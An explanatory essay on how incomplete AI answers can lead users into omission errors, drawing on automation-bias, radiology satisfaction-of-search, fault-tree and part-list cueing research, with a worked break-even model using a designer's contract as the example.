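# Incomplete AI answers and the checking people stop doing

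## What an incomplete answer is and how it can cut a search short

An incomplete answer from an AI system leaves out something the user needed, though everything it does say may be true. Suppose a freelance designer pastes a client's contract into a chatbot and asks it to list the problems. The chatbot correctly lists four: the client pays 90 days after the invoice, can cancel without a fee, can demand unlimited revisions, and will own the rejected drafts as well as the finished work. The designer gets the client to change those terms, then signs. But the list left out an indemnity clause, which obliges her to cover the client's costs if anyone sues over the work.

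The gap in the list is separate from the designer's mistake, which researchers on automation call an omission error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s, Skitka used the term for cases where people fail to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. If the designer had gone on to read the contract and found the indemnity, the list would still have been incomplete, but she would not have made an omission error. In a commission error, the user accepts something wrong because the aid stated it. The designer would have made one if the chatbot had wrongly told her that the contract limits her liability to her fee and she had signed because of that.

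An answer can be both incorrect and incomplete. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers, and sorted the answers by correctness and completeness separately. They treat incorrectness as a failure of precision (some of what the answer contains is false) and incompleteness as a failure of recall (some of what it should contain is missing). One answer about how engineers had characterised a microphone named all four kinds of measurement correctly but left out the calibration settings, and the experts thought it would mislead a reader who relied on it. The model was small and is now old, so the study is a better source for these distinctions than for how often current systems fail.

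The word "because" in the definition of an omission error matters, since the designer might have missed the indemnity anyway. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students nine simulated prescribing tasks, each with one medicine that the patient should not have received. The students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of tasks with no alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one, they missed the dangerous one in 77.8%. Lyell and colleagues count all of these misses as omission errors, but the faulty aid added only the 28.7 points between 49.1% and 77.8%.

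### Why a gap is harder to notice than a false statement

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because it gives the reader nothing to check. If the chatbot says that the contract caps liability, the designer can look for the cap. But if it leaves out the indemnity, she could verify all four problems on her list and still miss it. To find it, she must read the whole contract or already know what such contracts tend to contain.

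That dependence on prior expectation appears in *Making Absence Visible* (Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues, 2026), which studied charts rather than AI answers. The researchers showed 100 people bar charts in which one entity lacked categories that others had, such as a country that produced no hydroelectric power. When they asked an open question about how the entity compared, between 31% and 50% of responses mentioned something absent, with the higher figure coming from people who saw several example countries rather than a world average. When they then asked what seemed to be missing, between 88% and 91% did. The increase probably overstates the value of the prompt, because the prompted question always came second, on charts that people had already studied, and it invited the kind of wording that the researchers scored as a detection. Still, the charts were the same for both questions,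 and at least half of the responses to the open question did not mention the absence.

The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study knew what a complete answer should include because they had written the papers. Eight of the ten in the validation stage noticed without prompting that an answer had missed a paper's main point. They also worried that other readers would not know an answer had ignored an important section unless they had read the paper closely. People often ask chatbots about subjects they do not know well, which puts them in the same position as those readers.

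Language models that check other models' work have a similar difficulty. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and a copy containing a single error. In 298 pairs the error was a deleted fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it was an added or altered one. They then had a model score the notes against the consultation transcript, under eight different designs. Counting ties as half, the model ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with a deletion, where 50% is chance. They argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Still, the more sensitive of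 their two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

The evidence on people is less one-sided. *For the record*, a review by Fox and colleagues of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, draws on simulation studies to suggest that clinicians may find omissions particularly difficult to spot, because they have to recognise what is absent. But the review also cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. According to PCMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Four flawed drafts are too few to compare types of error reliably, and physicians know what a reply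 to a patient should contain, which may help them notice omissions. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that people in general can't see gaps. The physicians also missed most of the false statements, which shows that people don't always check a statement even when it is there to check.

### Three claims and the arithmetic that connects them

People who worry about incomplete answers usually claim that the answer omits things, that the user searches less after reading it, and that the user ends up with less than they would have found alone. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third. A user may distrust an answer with gaps and search as much as they would have otherwise. Another may search less because the answer covered nearly everything, and still end up with as much as they would have found alone.

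*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) conflates these claims. It combines an audit in which between 50% and 90% of the statements in AI responses lacked full support from the sources they cited with the finding that people click less on AI search results, and infers a real potential for more errors of human judgement. The inference may be right, but the audit concerns unsupported statements, which lead to commission errors rather than omission errors, and neither finding includes a comparison with what people would have concluded without the AI.

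Some simple algebra shows how much each claim contributes. Let *r* be the share of the real issues that the AI lists. The AI leaves out a share 1 − *r*, and the user's follow-up search finds some share *q* of those. Together the list and the follow-up search produce

*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*

of the issues. Let *s* be the share that the user would have found alone. The AI's help lowers the total only if *r* + (1 − *r*)*q* is less than *s*. Subtracting *r* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *r* turns this into a condition on the follow-up search:

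*q* < (*s* − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

Suppose the designer's contract has ten problems and she would have found six by reading it herself, so *s* is 0.6. The AI lists four, so *r* is 0.4. The break-even value of *q* is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so she must find two of the remaining six problems to match the six she would have found alone. If she signs without looking further, she has four, and if she finds three more, she has seven. The table keeps her unaided total at six and varies the length of the AI's list.

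| Issues the AI lists | Issues it leaves out | Further issues she must find to reach six | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | none (she already has eight) |

How hard it is to find two of the remaining six problems depends on which four the AI listed. If she would have spotted those four anyway, her usual search finds exactly two more, which brings her back to six, and any less careful search leaves her worse off. If they are the four she would have overlooked, her usual search would find all six of the others and bring her to ten, so she could do a third of that work and still break even. An AI that lists the obvious problems is therefore riskier for a given *r* than one that lists the obscure ones. The formula also treats *r* and *q* as independent, but they may be linked, because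 a longer list may look more complete and so discourage further searching.

Once *r* exceeds *s*, the total cannot fall, because even a user who does nothing further has more issues than she would have found alone. But the total counts every issue equally, and the omitted ones may be the ones that matter. Suppose the AI lists seven minor problems, while the designer alone would have found the indemnity and five minor ones. If she stops at the AI's list, she has seven issues instead of six, but she misses the indemnity and puts her savings at risk. If the indemnity matters as much as ten minor problems, the whole contract has a weight of 19, of which her own reading would have caught 15 and the AI's list catches 7. Measured by weight, *r* is 0.37 and *s* is 0.79, so the formula again gives a break-even point, which she can reach only by finding the indemnity.

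Skitka's flight experiment is a real case of *r* above *s*. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map while steering with a joystick, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave a wrong instruction on six and gave no alert on six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, against 0.18 for students without it, which is strong evidence that the aid made them less watchful. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because they got about eleven more right when the aid worked and about six fewer when it failed. The score counts a missed map marker the same as three gauges in the danger zone at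 once, so it doesn't show whether the aid would benefit a pilot overall.

By a similar calculation, the prescribing software would have to be wrong in about 59% of tasks before the students missed more dangerous medicines than they did with no alerts. Their miss rate was 8.3% when it was right and 77.8% when it was wrong. The calculation assumes that more failures wouldn't reduce their trust in the software, which seems unlikely. It also leaves out false alarms, which led students to withhold a safe medicine in 64.3% of the tasks where they occurred.

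### What each kind of study can establish

Studies that compare AI answers with a full list of what they should contain measure *r*. In *ContractEval* (2025), a test of language models on commercial contracts, the rate at which models wrongly answered that no related clause existed ranged from zero for one small open model to over 30% for another. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. These results are for 2025 models, and failing to find any related clause is a narrower failure than leaving problems off a list. Such studies also depend on the quality of the full list. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as answer keys, every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript of its consultation. Measuring *r* also involves no users, so it cannot show what people did after getting an answer.

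Browsing records can show that people who see an AI answer open fewer websites or end their session sooner, which is evidence that they search less. But the records don't show what each person needed to find, so they can't be used to work out *q* or *s*, or to tell whether clicks fell because the answer was sufficient or only because it looked sufficient. Surveys have the same limit, and they also rely on people's own accounts of how carefully they check.

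Laboratory studies without AI can isolate the mechanism. The best-known effect they examine is satisfaction of search in radiology. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, define it as a drop in the detection of a further abnormality once a reader has found one. Studies like these suggest that a partial finding can lower *q*, but they don't show by how much for someone reading a chatbot's list.

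To test whether people end up with less, an experiment needs a known set of issues and a group that works unaided. The studies by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues have both, as does a more recent experiment in which programmers reviewed code starting from an AI's list of problems. An experiment in which everyone has the AI can measure *q* but not *s*, and a low *q* alone does not prove harm.

The value of *s* also depends on what "alone" means. A list of four problems out of ten is probably a poor substitute for a lawyer's review, but it might be better or worse than a web search. Many people would have signed the contract without reading it. For them *s* is zero, so the list is a gain of four real problems.

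## Reader experiments in radiology: misses after a first finding

The longest-running research on whether one finding leads people to miss others comes from radiology, where a single film can show several abnormalities and the reader must report all of them. Adamo and colleagues trace the idea to Tuddenham, who suggested in 1962 that radiologists who find one abnormality feel satisfied that they have explained the film and stop looking too soon. He proposed that they scan each film in a fixed order instead, such as from left to right. The name "satisfaction of search" comes from his explanation, which nobody tested for about thirty years.

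### The 1990 experiment

A fair test needs pairs of films that differ only in whether they show an extra abnormality, and real patients do not provide such pairs. For *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues created them by adding a simulated nodule to chest films that already showed abnormalities, which they called native lesions. A nodule is a small round spot that can indicate a tumour. The added nodule never overlapped the native lesion, which was physically identical in both versions. Readers interpreted the films with and without the nodule, and the researchers analysed only the responses about the native lesion. If readers did worse on the native lesion when the nodule was present, the nodule was the likely cause.

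The researchers used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, because a simple count of abnormalities caught would give a perfect score to a reader who called every film abnormal. An ROC curve plots the share of abnormal films that a reader correctly reports against the share of normal films that they wrongly report, at each level of confidence. The area under the curve is the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal film as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 is perfect.

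The average area across readers fell when the nodule was present (p = 0.025), as did a related measure of how well readers separated abnormal films from normal ones (p = 0.017). The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all the readers' ratings into one curve (p = 0.080 for the area and 0.047 for the related measure). The experiment is good evidence that adding a nodule made readers worse at detecting something else on the same film. It is weaker evidence that *finding* the nodule did so, because the analysis ignored the order in which readers found things. Adamo and colleagues point out that an extra abnormality might do some harm just by being there, and they think future studies should measure that effect separately.

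### Why detection rates for later findings can mislead

Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, cites a study by Ashman, Yu and Wolfe of bone films from cases with several abnormalities. Readers detected about 78% of first findings and about 40% of second and third findings.

Some of that gap would appear even if finding one abnormality had no effect on finding another, because readers tend to find the easiest abnormality first and the ones left over are harder. Suppose a film shows an obvious fracture that readers catch 80% of the time and a subtle one that they catch 40% of the time, and neither affects the other. Readers will miss both on 12% of films, so they will find at least one on 88%. They will find both on 32%, which is only 36% of the films on which they found something. The fall from 88% to 36% is as steep as the one in the bone films, even though finding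 one fracture in this example does not impair the search for the other. Unlike Berbaum's group, Ashman and colleagues did not compare matched versions of the same film, so their figures cannot separate the effect of harder remaining abnormalities from that of a worse search.

Psychologists had the same problem when they began studying the effect around 2010. In their usual task, people look for Ts among shapes resembling Ls, and some screens contain both a dark T and a faint one. Researchers compared how often people found the faint T after the dark one with how often they found a faint T on its own. But this comparison excludes the screens on which the faint T was easy enough to find first, so it overstates the effect.

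Becker, Anderson and Brascamp proposed a correction in 2020 that uses only the screens with both targets. Let *a* be the share of those screens on which people find the faint T. Among the screens on which they find both, let *w* be the share on which they find the faint one second. Now take the screens on which people found the dark T first, or found only the dark T. If the two targets do not affect each other, the share of these on which people also find the faint T should be

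*aw* / (*aw* + 1 − *a*)

The chance of finding the dark T appears in every term, so it cancels out. If *a* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.75, the expected share is 0.45/0.85, or 53%. A researcher who expected 60% would wrongly report a loss of seven percentage points.

Adamo and colleagues show how much the method matters by applying four versions of it to the same data. The effect was 1.63 standard deviations with the comparison that many laboratory studies had used and 0.95, about 40% smaller, with the new, corrected one.

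### Readers kept looking

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, timed ten observers and found that total search time was the same whether a film had two abnormalities, one or none. If Tuddenham was right, they should have spent less time on films with two than on films with one, because they would have come across one of the two sooner and then stopped. The observers were still worse at detecting native abnormalities when a nodule had been added. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, observers found the added nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25, and they made their false reports at 33.

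That is a serious problem for the name, though total time is a crude measure, since a reader can look for just as long and take in less. Berbaum and colleagues related the effect both to the nodule capturing attention and to readers strategically halting their search. They also found that interrupting readers to time them was enough to lower their accuracy. A 1995 study by Samuel and colleagues found shorter searches on films with several abnormalities, but it gave radiologists at most 30 seconds per film, and Adamo and colleagues note that time ran out on more than 80% of trials.

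Kundel and colleagues used eye tracking to sort misses into three kinds by how long a reader's eyes rested on the abnormality. In a search error, the reader never looks at it. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it too briefly to recognise it as abnormal, which Taylor puts at less than 0.48 seconds. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for longer but fails to recognise it as abnormal or dismisses it. Stopping the search early should produce search errors.

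Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, recorded the gaze of 20 radiologists on ten chest films, each with and without an added nodule. The radiologists again detected fewer of the films' original abnormalities when the nodule was present. But they looked at the abnormalities they missed for an average of 7.80 seconds with the nodule and 7.45 seconds without it, so the nodule did not cause misses by drawing their eyes away. Samuel and colleagues found that readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

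The finding that readers looked at the abnormalities they missed is more secure than the division of those misses into recognition and decision errors. A single half-second cut-off for gaze time cannot suit every abnormality, and Berbaum's group found fewer decision errors when radiologists described their search aloud than when the group inferred their decisions from gaze. Both kinds of error, however, occur while the reader is still searching.

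Contrast images of the abdomen, which use a dye to make the gut stand out, are an exception. Radiologists report fewer abnormalities outside the gut on these images than on plain films. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996), in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, tracked the gaze of ten radiologists and found that they spent less time on the areas without dye than on the same areas of plain films. Most of their errors on the contrast images came from faulty scanning. The researchers had picked the patients whose contrast images produced the largest drops in reported abnormalities in an earlier experiment, so the size of the effect is probably not typical. Still, the study shows that the cause of misses can differ between types of image.

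In laboratory searches with letters, Cain, Adamo and Mitroff found that when people missed a second target, they had never looked at it about half the time, although they rarely stopped searching right after finding the first. Adamo and colleagues suggest that radiologists are better at looking in the right places because they know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas the letters appear at random.

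### Missing an abnormality and declining to report it

A reader can see an abnormality and still not report it. Suppose a radiologist rates suspicious spots from 1 to 4 and reports anything rated 2 or higher. After finding a nodule, she reports only spots rated 3 or higher. Her ratings are as good as before, but she now reports fewer real abnormalities and raises fewer false alarms. She has moved to a different point on the same ROC curve, so the area under it has not changed. If finding the nodule had made her worse at telling abnormal spots from normal ones, the area would have shrunk.

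In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest images, half of them with a test abnormality, both with and without an added nodule. The nodule had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.93) or inspection time (p = 0.58), but it made the radiologists less willing to report the other abnormalities (p < 0.001). When the researchers reanalysed their early studies with modern methods, they found a real loss of accuracy and the same reluctance, which they had overlooked. The review by Adamo and colleagues describes the early misses as mainly a loss of accuracy, which understates the reluctance.

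Nobody has explained why the loss of accuracy disappeared. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in how radiologists train and work are responsible. The early studies also used film, while the later ones used digital images. A patient is no better off if the radiologist saw the abnormality but did not report it than if the radiologist never saw it. The difference matters more for preventing the error, because telling readers to look harder will not help those who already looked but set too high a bar for reporting what they saw.

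### Injuries that did not hide others

Studies of trauma patients have produced contradictory results. For *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures* (2012), Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues built 70 simulated patients from X-rays of three parts of the body. Depending on the condition, the first part showed either no injury or a major injury that needed immediate treatment. The 24 participants then looked for subtle fractures in the other two parts. The major injury did not reduce their accuracy. Earlier experiments had given the same result when the major injury appeared on a CT scan and the subtle fractures on ordinary X-rays.

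Minor fractures, by contrast, had substantially reduced the detection of subtle ones. If readers relaxed after finding the most serious injury, one would expect the opposite. Yet Adamo and colleagues describe a 2001 trauma study in which the effect was smaller when both fractures were minor than when one was major. The studies used different images and readers, and the conflict is unresolved. A severe injury may lead radiologists to expect more damage, but these experiments did not test that.

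In the reader studies, finding or merely viewing one abnormality sometimes reduced the reporting of others, and the effect varied with the type of image and the kind of abnormality. Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology, but this figure is for particular examinations and is not an average for the whole field.

### Rival explanations

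Adamo and colleagues prefer the term "subsequent search misses" to "satisfaction of search" because the evidence did not fit the older name and the newer one does not assume a cause. Their review compares three explanations from radiology.

Some laboratory results support the early-stopping explanation, even though it did badly in the chest studies. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff found that people who spent less time searching after finding one target were more likely to miss another, even after the researchers accounted for how well each person sustained attention in a separate task. Stothart and Brockmole sometimes asked people who had found a target whether they expected a second, and those who tended to expect one searched for longer. But these are correlations between people. A careful person may both search for longer and notice more, so the results do not prove that people who missed targets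 would have found them by searching longer.

Another explanation is that finding one target primes people to look for similar ones, so they overlook different ones. Biggs and colleagues tested this in a simulated baggage check with close to 100 possible targets. People missed the second target less often when it shared a colour or a category with the first, such as bullets after a gun, and least often when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so this can't be the whole explanation.

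According to the third account, the first target uses up some of the attention and memory people need to find the next. When Cain and Mitroff removed the first target from the screen once people had found it, people missed fewer second targets. In other experiments, clutter around a second target made people more likely to miss it, but the same kind of clutter did not have this effect around a lone target. People were also more likely to miss a second target if they looked at it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after looking at the first, when people are known to be poor at identifying new things.

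Adamo and colleagues consider the attention and memory account strongly supported, but they criticise it for not specifying why a target should keep using resources after people have found it. They propose that people hold the found target in visual memory as a pattern for the rest of the search. The pattern takes up capacity, steers them towards similar items and fades with time, which would explain some of the evidence for each of the other accounts. They acknowledge that the theory is largely untested.

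### Rare second targets

What people expect to find also affects how they search. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, asked untrained participants to find faint, semi-transparent faces in busy photographs of natural scenes, chosen to resemble dense breast tissue. Each image contained zero, one or two faces. Participants were less likely to find a faint face when the image also contained an obvious one, and the difference was larger for a group that rarely saw images with two faces. The researchers attribute the extra misses to participants ending their search early because a second face was unlikely.

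Ten earlier experiments by Fleck, Samei and Mitroff support the same conclusion. According to the abstract, which the blog beSpacific reproduces, the effect depended on how often each type of target appeared, on rewards and time pressure, and on how many targets people expected.

Stopping sooner can be reasonable when second targets are rare. If only one image in a hundred holds a second face, searching every image again takes a lot of time for one extra find. But a miss is serious when the second target is a cancer. The result also suggests that reader studies may understate how often radiologists miss a second abnormality in ordinary practice. In the 2015 chest study, half of the images showed a test abnormality, so radiologists had more reason to keep looking after finding the nodule than they would if they seldom saw two separate abnormalities in one patient.

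People who use AI could develop a similar expectation. Users of a chatbot that usually lists every problem learn that searching further rarely turns up more, so they may check the most complete systems least carefully. This is a prediction from the laboratory experiment, in which people looked for faces in photographs.

### When a machine supplies the first finding

In the classic experiments, readers find the nodule themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to list the problems in a contract receives the findings without searching, perhaps with no effort, and may assume the list is complete. The radiology evidence can therefore support worries about AI only if a finding someone else supplies has the same effect as one the reader makes.

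The closest test is *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007), in which 16 observers read 57 chest films twice, once with an added nodule and once without. When the nodule was there, a simulated computer prompt pointed to it and was never wrong. The observers had to accept or reject the marked spot, then describe anything else abnormal on the film. They reported more of the added nodules than observers in a previous study without prompts, 49 against 43. But their accuracy on the abnormalities already on the films fell, from an ROC area of 0.68 without the nodule to 0.65 with it.

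The effect persisted when a machine supplied the first finding, at least for a machine that marked one type of abnormality. But the drop was small and only just significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The prompt also appeared only on films with the nodule, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. To isolate the prompt's effect, Berbaum and colleagues compared the drop with that in their earlier study and found no significant difference (p = 0.52). On this evidence, the prompt did not eliminate the problem or clearly make it worse.

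They found signs that observers with prompts were more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p = 0.052), and suggested that these observers might have been searching less. That inference is weak without eye tracking, because the 2015 study found the same reluctance with no change in inspection time. The work with contrast images of the abdomen is better evidence that a highlight can reduce search elsewhere, because the researchers recorded radiologists' gaze. But the dye only makes part of the body easier to see, while an AI's mark tells the reader that something there is abnormal.

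A newer eye-tracking study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), was a pilot with three radiologists on how boxes drawn around suspected lesions affect the reading of chest films. The abnormal films had a solitary nodule or mass, so the design suits studying how boxes change the way radiologists look, but not whether marking one abnormality leads them to miss another.

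Information from outside the image can also make readers more accurate. Taylor cites a study in which the relevant clinical history raised accuracy on chest films from 16% to 72% among trainees and from 38% to 84% among experienced radiologists. He attributes the gain to readers knowing what to look for, and warns that a wrong or distracting history can lead them to look in the wrong place. An AI's list could help or mislead in the same way, depending on whether it directs the user towards the problems it omits or away from them.

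Radiologists have a separate term, satisfaction of report, for when a reader accepts a previous report without reassessing the image and so repeats its mistakes. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, extend the term to breast imaging with AI. In their example, an ultrasound report mentions a suspicious lesion in the left breast, the AI flags the same lesion on the mammogram, and the radiologist agrees and stops looking. She misses a small cluster of calcium deposits in the right breast, which could be an early cancer.

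This example is a better match for a chatbot's list than satisfaction of search is, because the radiologist, like the chatbot's user, relies on a conclusion that came from elsewhere. But it is hypothetical. Conti and colleagues describe the influence of AI on satisfaction of report as theoretical and say that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited. They also think AI could reduce the bias by giving an independent second reading.

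The cited trial evidence favours AI overall. In a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening, AI-supported reading found 244 cancers, compared with 203 for the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by almost half. Readers examined each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks, so the trial doesn't show what happens when the marks come first. The higher number of cancers found also doesn't rule out that readers overlooked a second lesion in some of the women.

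### What carries over to AI answers

Radiologists have tested whether one abnormality can reduce the reporting of another, and in at least one experiment they supplied the first finding to the reader. Applying these results to AI's text answers is an assumption. In a chest film, the second abnormality is already in view, and the usual failure is to look at it without recognising or reporting it. The missing part of an AI's answer is usually somewhere else, such as in a contract the user has not opened or on a website they have not visited, so the user has to start a search to find it.

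Some of the explanations for radiologists' misses therefore don't apply here. A half-second lapse in attention cannot explain why the designer never reads the indemnity clause. The load on visual memory probably can't either, since her list of four problems stays on the screen. Similarity might matter if a list full of payment problems leads her to look for more payment problems. Early stopping and low expectations transfer most easily, because they concern the decision to keep searching rather than the perception of an image. The analogy depends most on early stopping, which the chest studies supported least, so those studies are poor evidence for it. The analogy may still hold, because a chatbot user can stop far more completely than a radiologist who has a film in front of them.

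Text may also be easier to search than an image. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, note that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked and find it hard to check every item in a scene. The designer can read a contract's numbered clauses from beginning to end, much as Tuddenham wanted radiologists to scan a film. If she does, she has less reason than a radiologist to lose her place.

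The reluctance that Berbaum's group found might carry over too. The designer could notice the indemnity while reading and think it odd, but decide it must be normal because the chatbot didn't mention it. She would then sign even though her search had found the clause. An experiment that counted only what users reported would record the same omission error as if she had never read it.

The size of the radiology effect does not convert into a value for *q*, because ROC area, which fell from 0.68 to 0.65, measures how well readers separate abnormal films from normal ones, not what share of the problems they find. The radiologists' job was also to examine the whole film, whereas the designer may have asked for a list so that she would not have to read the contract.

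## Psychology experiments on people given part of a list

Most of the radiologists found the first abnormality themselves, whereas a chatbot's user is given a list. In psychology experiments closer to the user's situation, researchers give people an incomplete list or account and test how much they think is missing, whether they can remember the rest, and how well informed they feel. None of these experiments used AI or gave people a source in which to look for the missing material.

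### Causes missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge a fault tree for a car that will not start. The figures come from a later chapter by the same researchers, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of 93 people saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch on their tree caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

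People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of every 100 failures to "all other problems" and another 39 to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. People whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14.0.

Even that small rise comes mostly from the rule that the estimates had to add up to 100. If people had forgotten the missing branches entirely and scaled up the rest, "all other problems" would still have grown from 7.8 to 12.8. The table applies the same calculation to each group's figures.

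| Who saw a shortened tree | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if they ignored the missing branches | "Other" as they estimated it | "Other" if they fully allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

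The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to fully allow for the missing branches, while the students who saw the same tree made about 4% of it. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The mechanics still gave "all other problems" less than half of what they should have.

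"Should" here means consistent with the estimates of people who saw the full tree. The researchers did not compare anyone's estimates with records of real breakdowns, and naming a cause may itself lead people to overestimate it. The experiment shows that estimates depended heavily on which causes the diagram named, but not which group was closer to the truth.

In a second study, the same researchers replicated the result and also found that people with a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start in the first place. If the same holds for contracts, a chatbot that lists four problems instead of eight will make the whole contract look safer.

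### Why people allow too little for what is missing

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the habit of judging something to be common if examples come to mind easily. A branch on the page comes to mind more easily than one the reader has to think up. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested that explanation and two others, ambiguity and credibility. The ambiguity explanation is that people are unsure what each category covers and may count a missing cause under a branch they can see. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, so they conclude that anything missing must be minor.

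Credibility matters most for AI, because it would make people's small allowance for missing causes partly reasonable. A diagram normally includes the main causes, but the researchers had deliberately removed some of them. A designer who trusts a chatbot to put serious problems first makes the same inference when she assumes that whatever it left out is trivial. That assumption will serve her well if the chatbot usually omits only minor wording problems, but it will lead her to sign a contract with an indemnity in it if the chatbot misses the clause.

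In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not fully adjust for the missing categories.

In the second experiment, people who came up with fewer causes of failure gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who came up with more. One would expect the opposite if people simply counted the causes they could think of. The proposed explanation is that people found it difficult to produce many causes and took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Two further experiments suggested that this feeling of ease or difficulty influenced people with less knowledge, while people with more knowledge relied on the causes they had recalled. A novice who tries hard to think of what a chatbot left out could therefore become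 more confident that its list is complete.

Going by these experiments, users will underestimate what an AI's list omits, even with a notice that it may be incomplete. However, the experiments measured only people's estimates, and participants had no real broken-down car to inspect. Someone who thinks a list is nearly complete may still check the contract if the stakes are high.

### Recalling the rest of a list

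Sometimes people need to remember the items missing from a list. The designer might try to recall which terms caused trouble in her earlier contracts, or a patient might try to recall every symptom to mention to a doctor. An incomplete list could make the rest harder to recall.

In a typical experiment on part-list cueing, people study a list of words and later try to recall it. Some of them receive a random selection of the words as hints. The researchers then compare how many of the *remaining* words each group recalls. The hints often make people worse at recalling the rest, an effect usually credited to a 1968 study by Slamecka. According to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, researchers first dismissed it as an artefact of the procedure, but it has since proved very robust. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, review three explanations:

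- **Blocking.** Seeing the hints strengthens people's memory of them, so the hints keep coming to mind in place of the other words.
- **Inhibition.** People silently retrieve the hints, and this suppresses their memory of the other words.
- **Strategy disruption.** People have organised the words in their own order, and the hints force them to recall in a different one.

No single explanation fits all the results. Hints also impair recognition, in which people only have to say whether a word was on the list. That fits inhibition best, because people who are shown the word don't need to search for it in any order. But in some experiments the impairment disappeared on a second test without the hints, which fits strategy disruption, since people could return to their own order, whereas blocking and inhibition should last.

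Bäuml and Aslan proposed that the cause of the impairment depends on how people learned the list. After the researchers removed the hints, the impairment remained in people who had studied the words once without linking them closely, but disappeared in people who had formed strong links between the words. Lehmer and Bäuml cite a study by Muntean and Kimball as a contrary result, so this distinction is not settled.

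Hints can also help. In one experiment, they impaired people's recall of a list a few minutes after studying it but improved recall after 48 hours. They also helped when the researchers had told people to forget the list, or had given them an imagination task that changed their frame of mind. Lehmer and Bäuml suggest that hints help people return to the mental context in which they learned the words, and that this outweighs the harm when the context has faded. The benefit appeared when people had not linked the words closely, but if they had, the hints made no difference while present.

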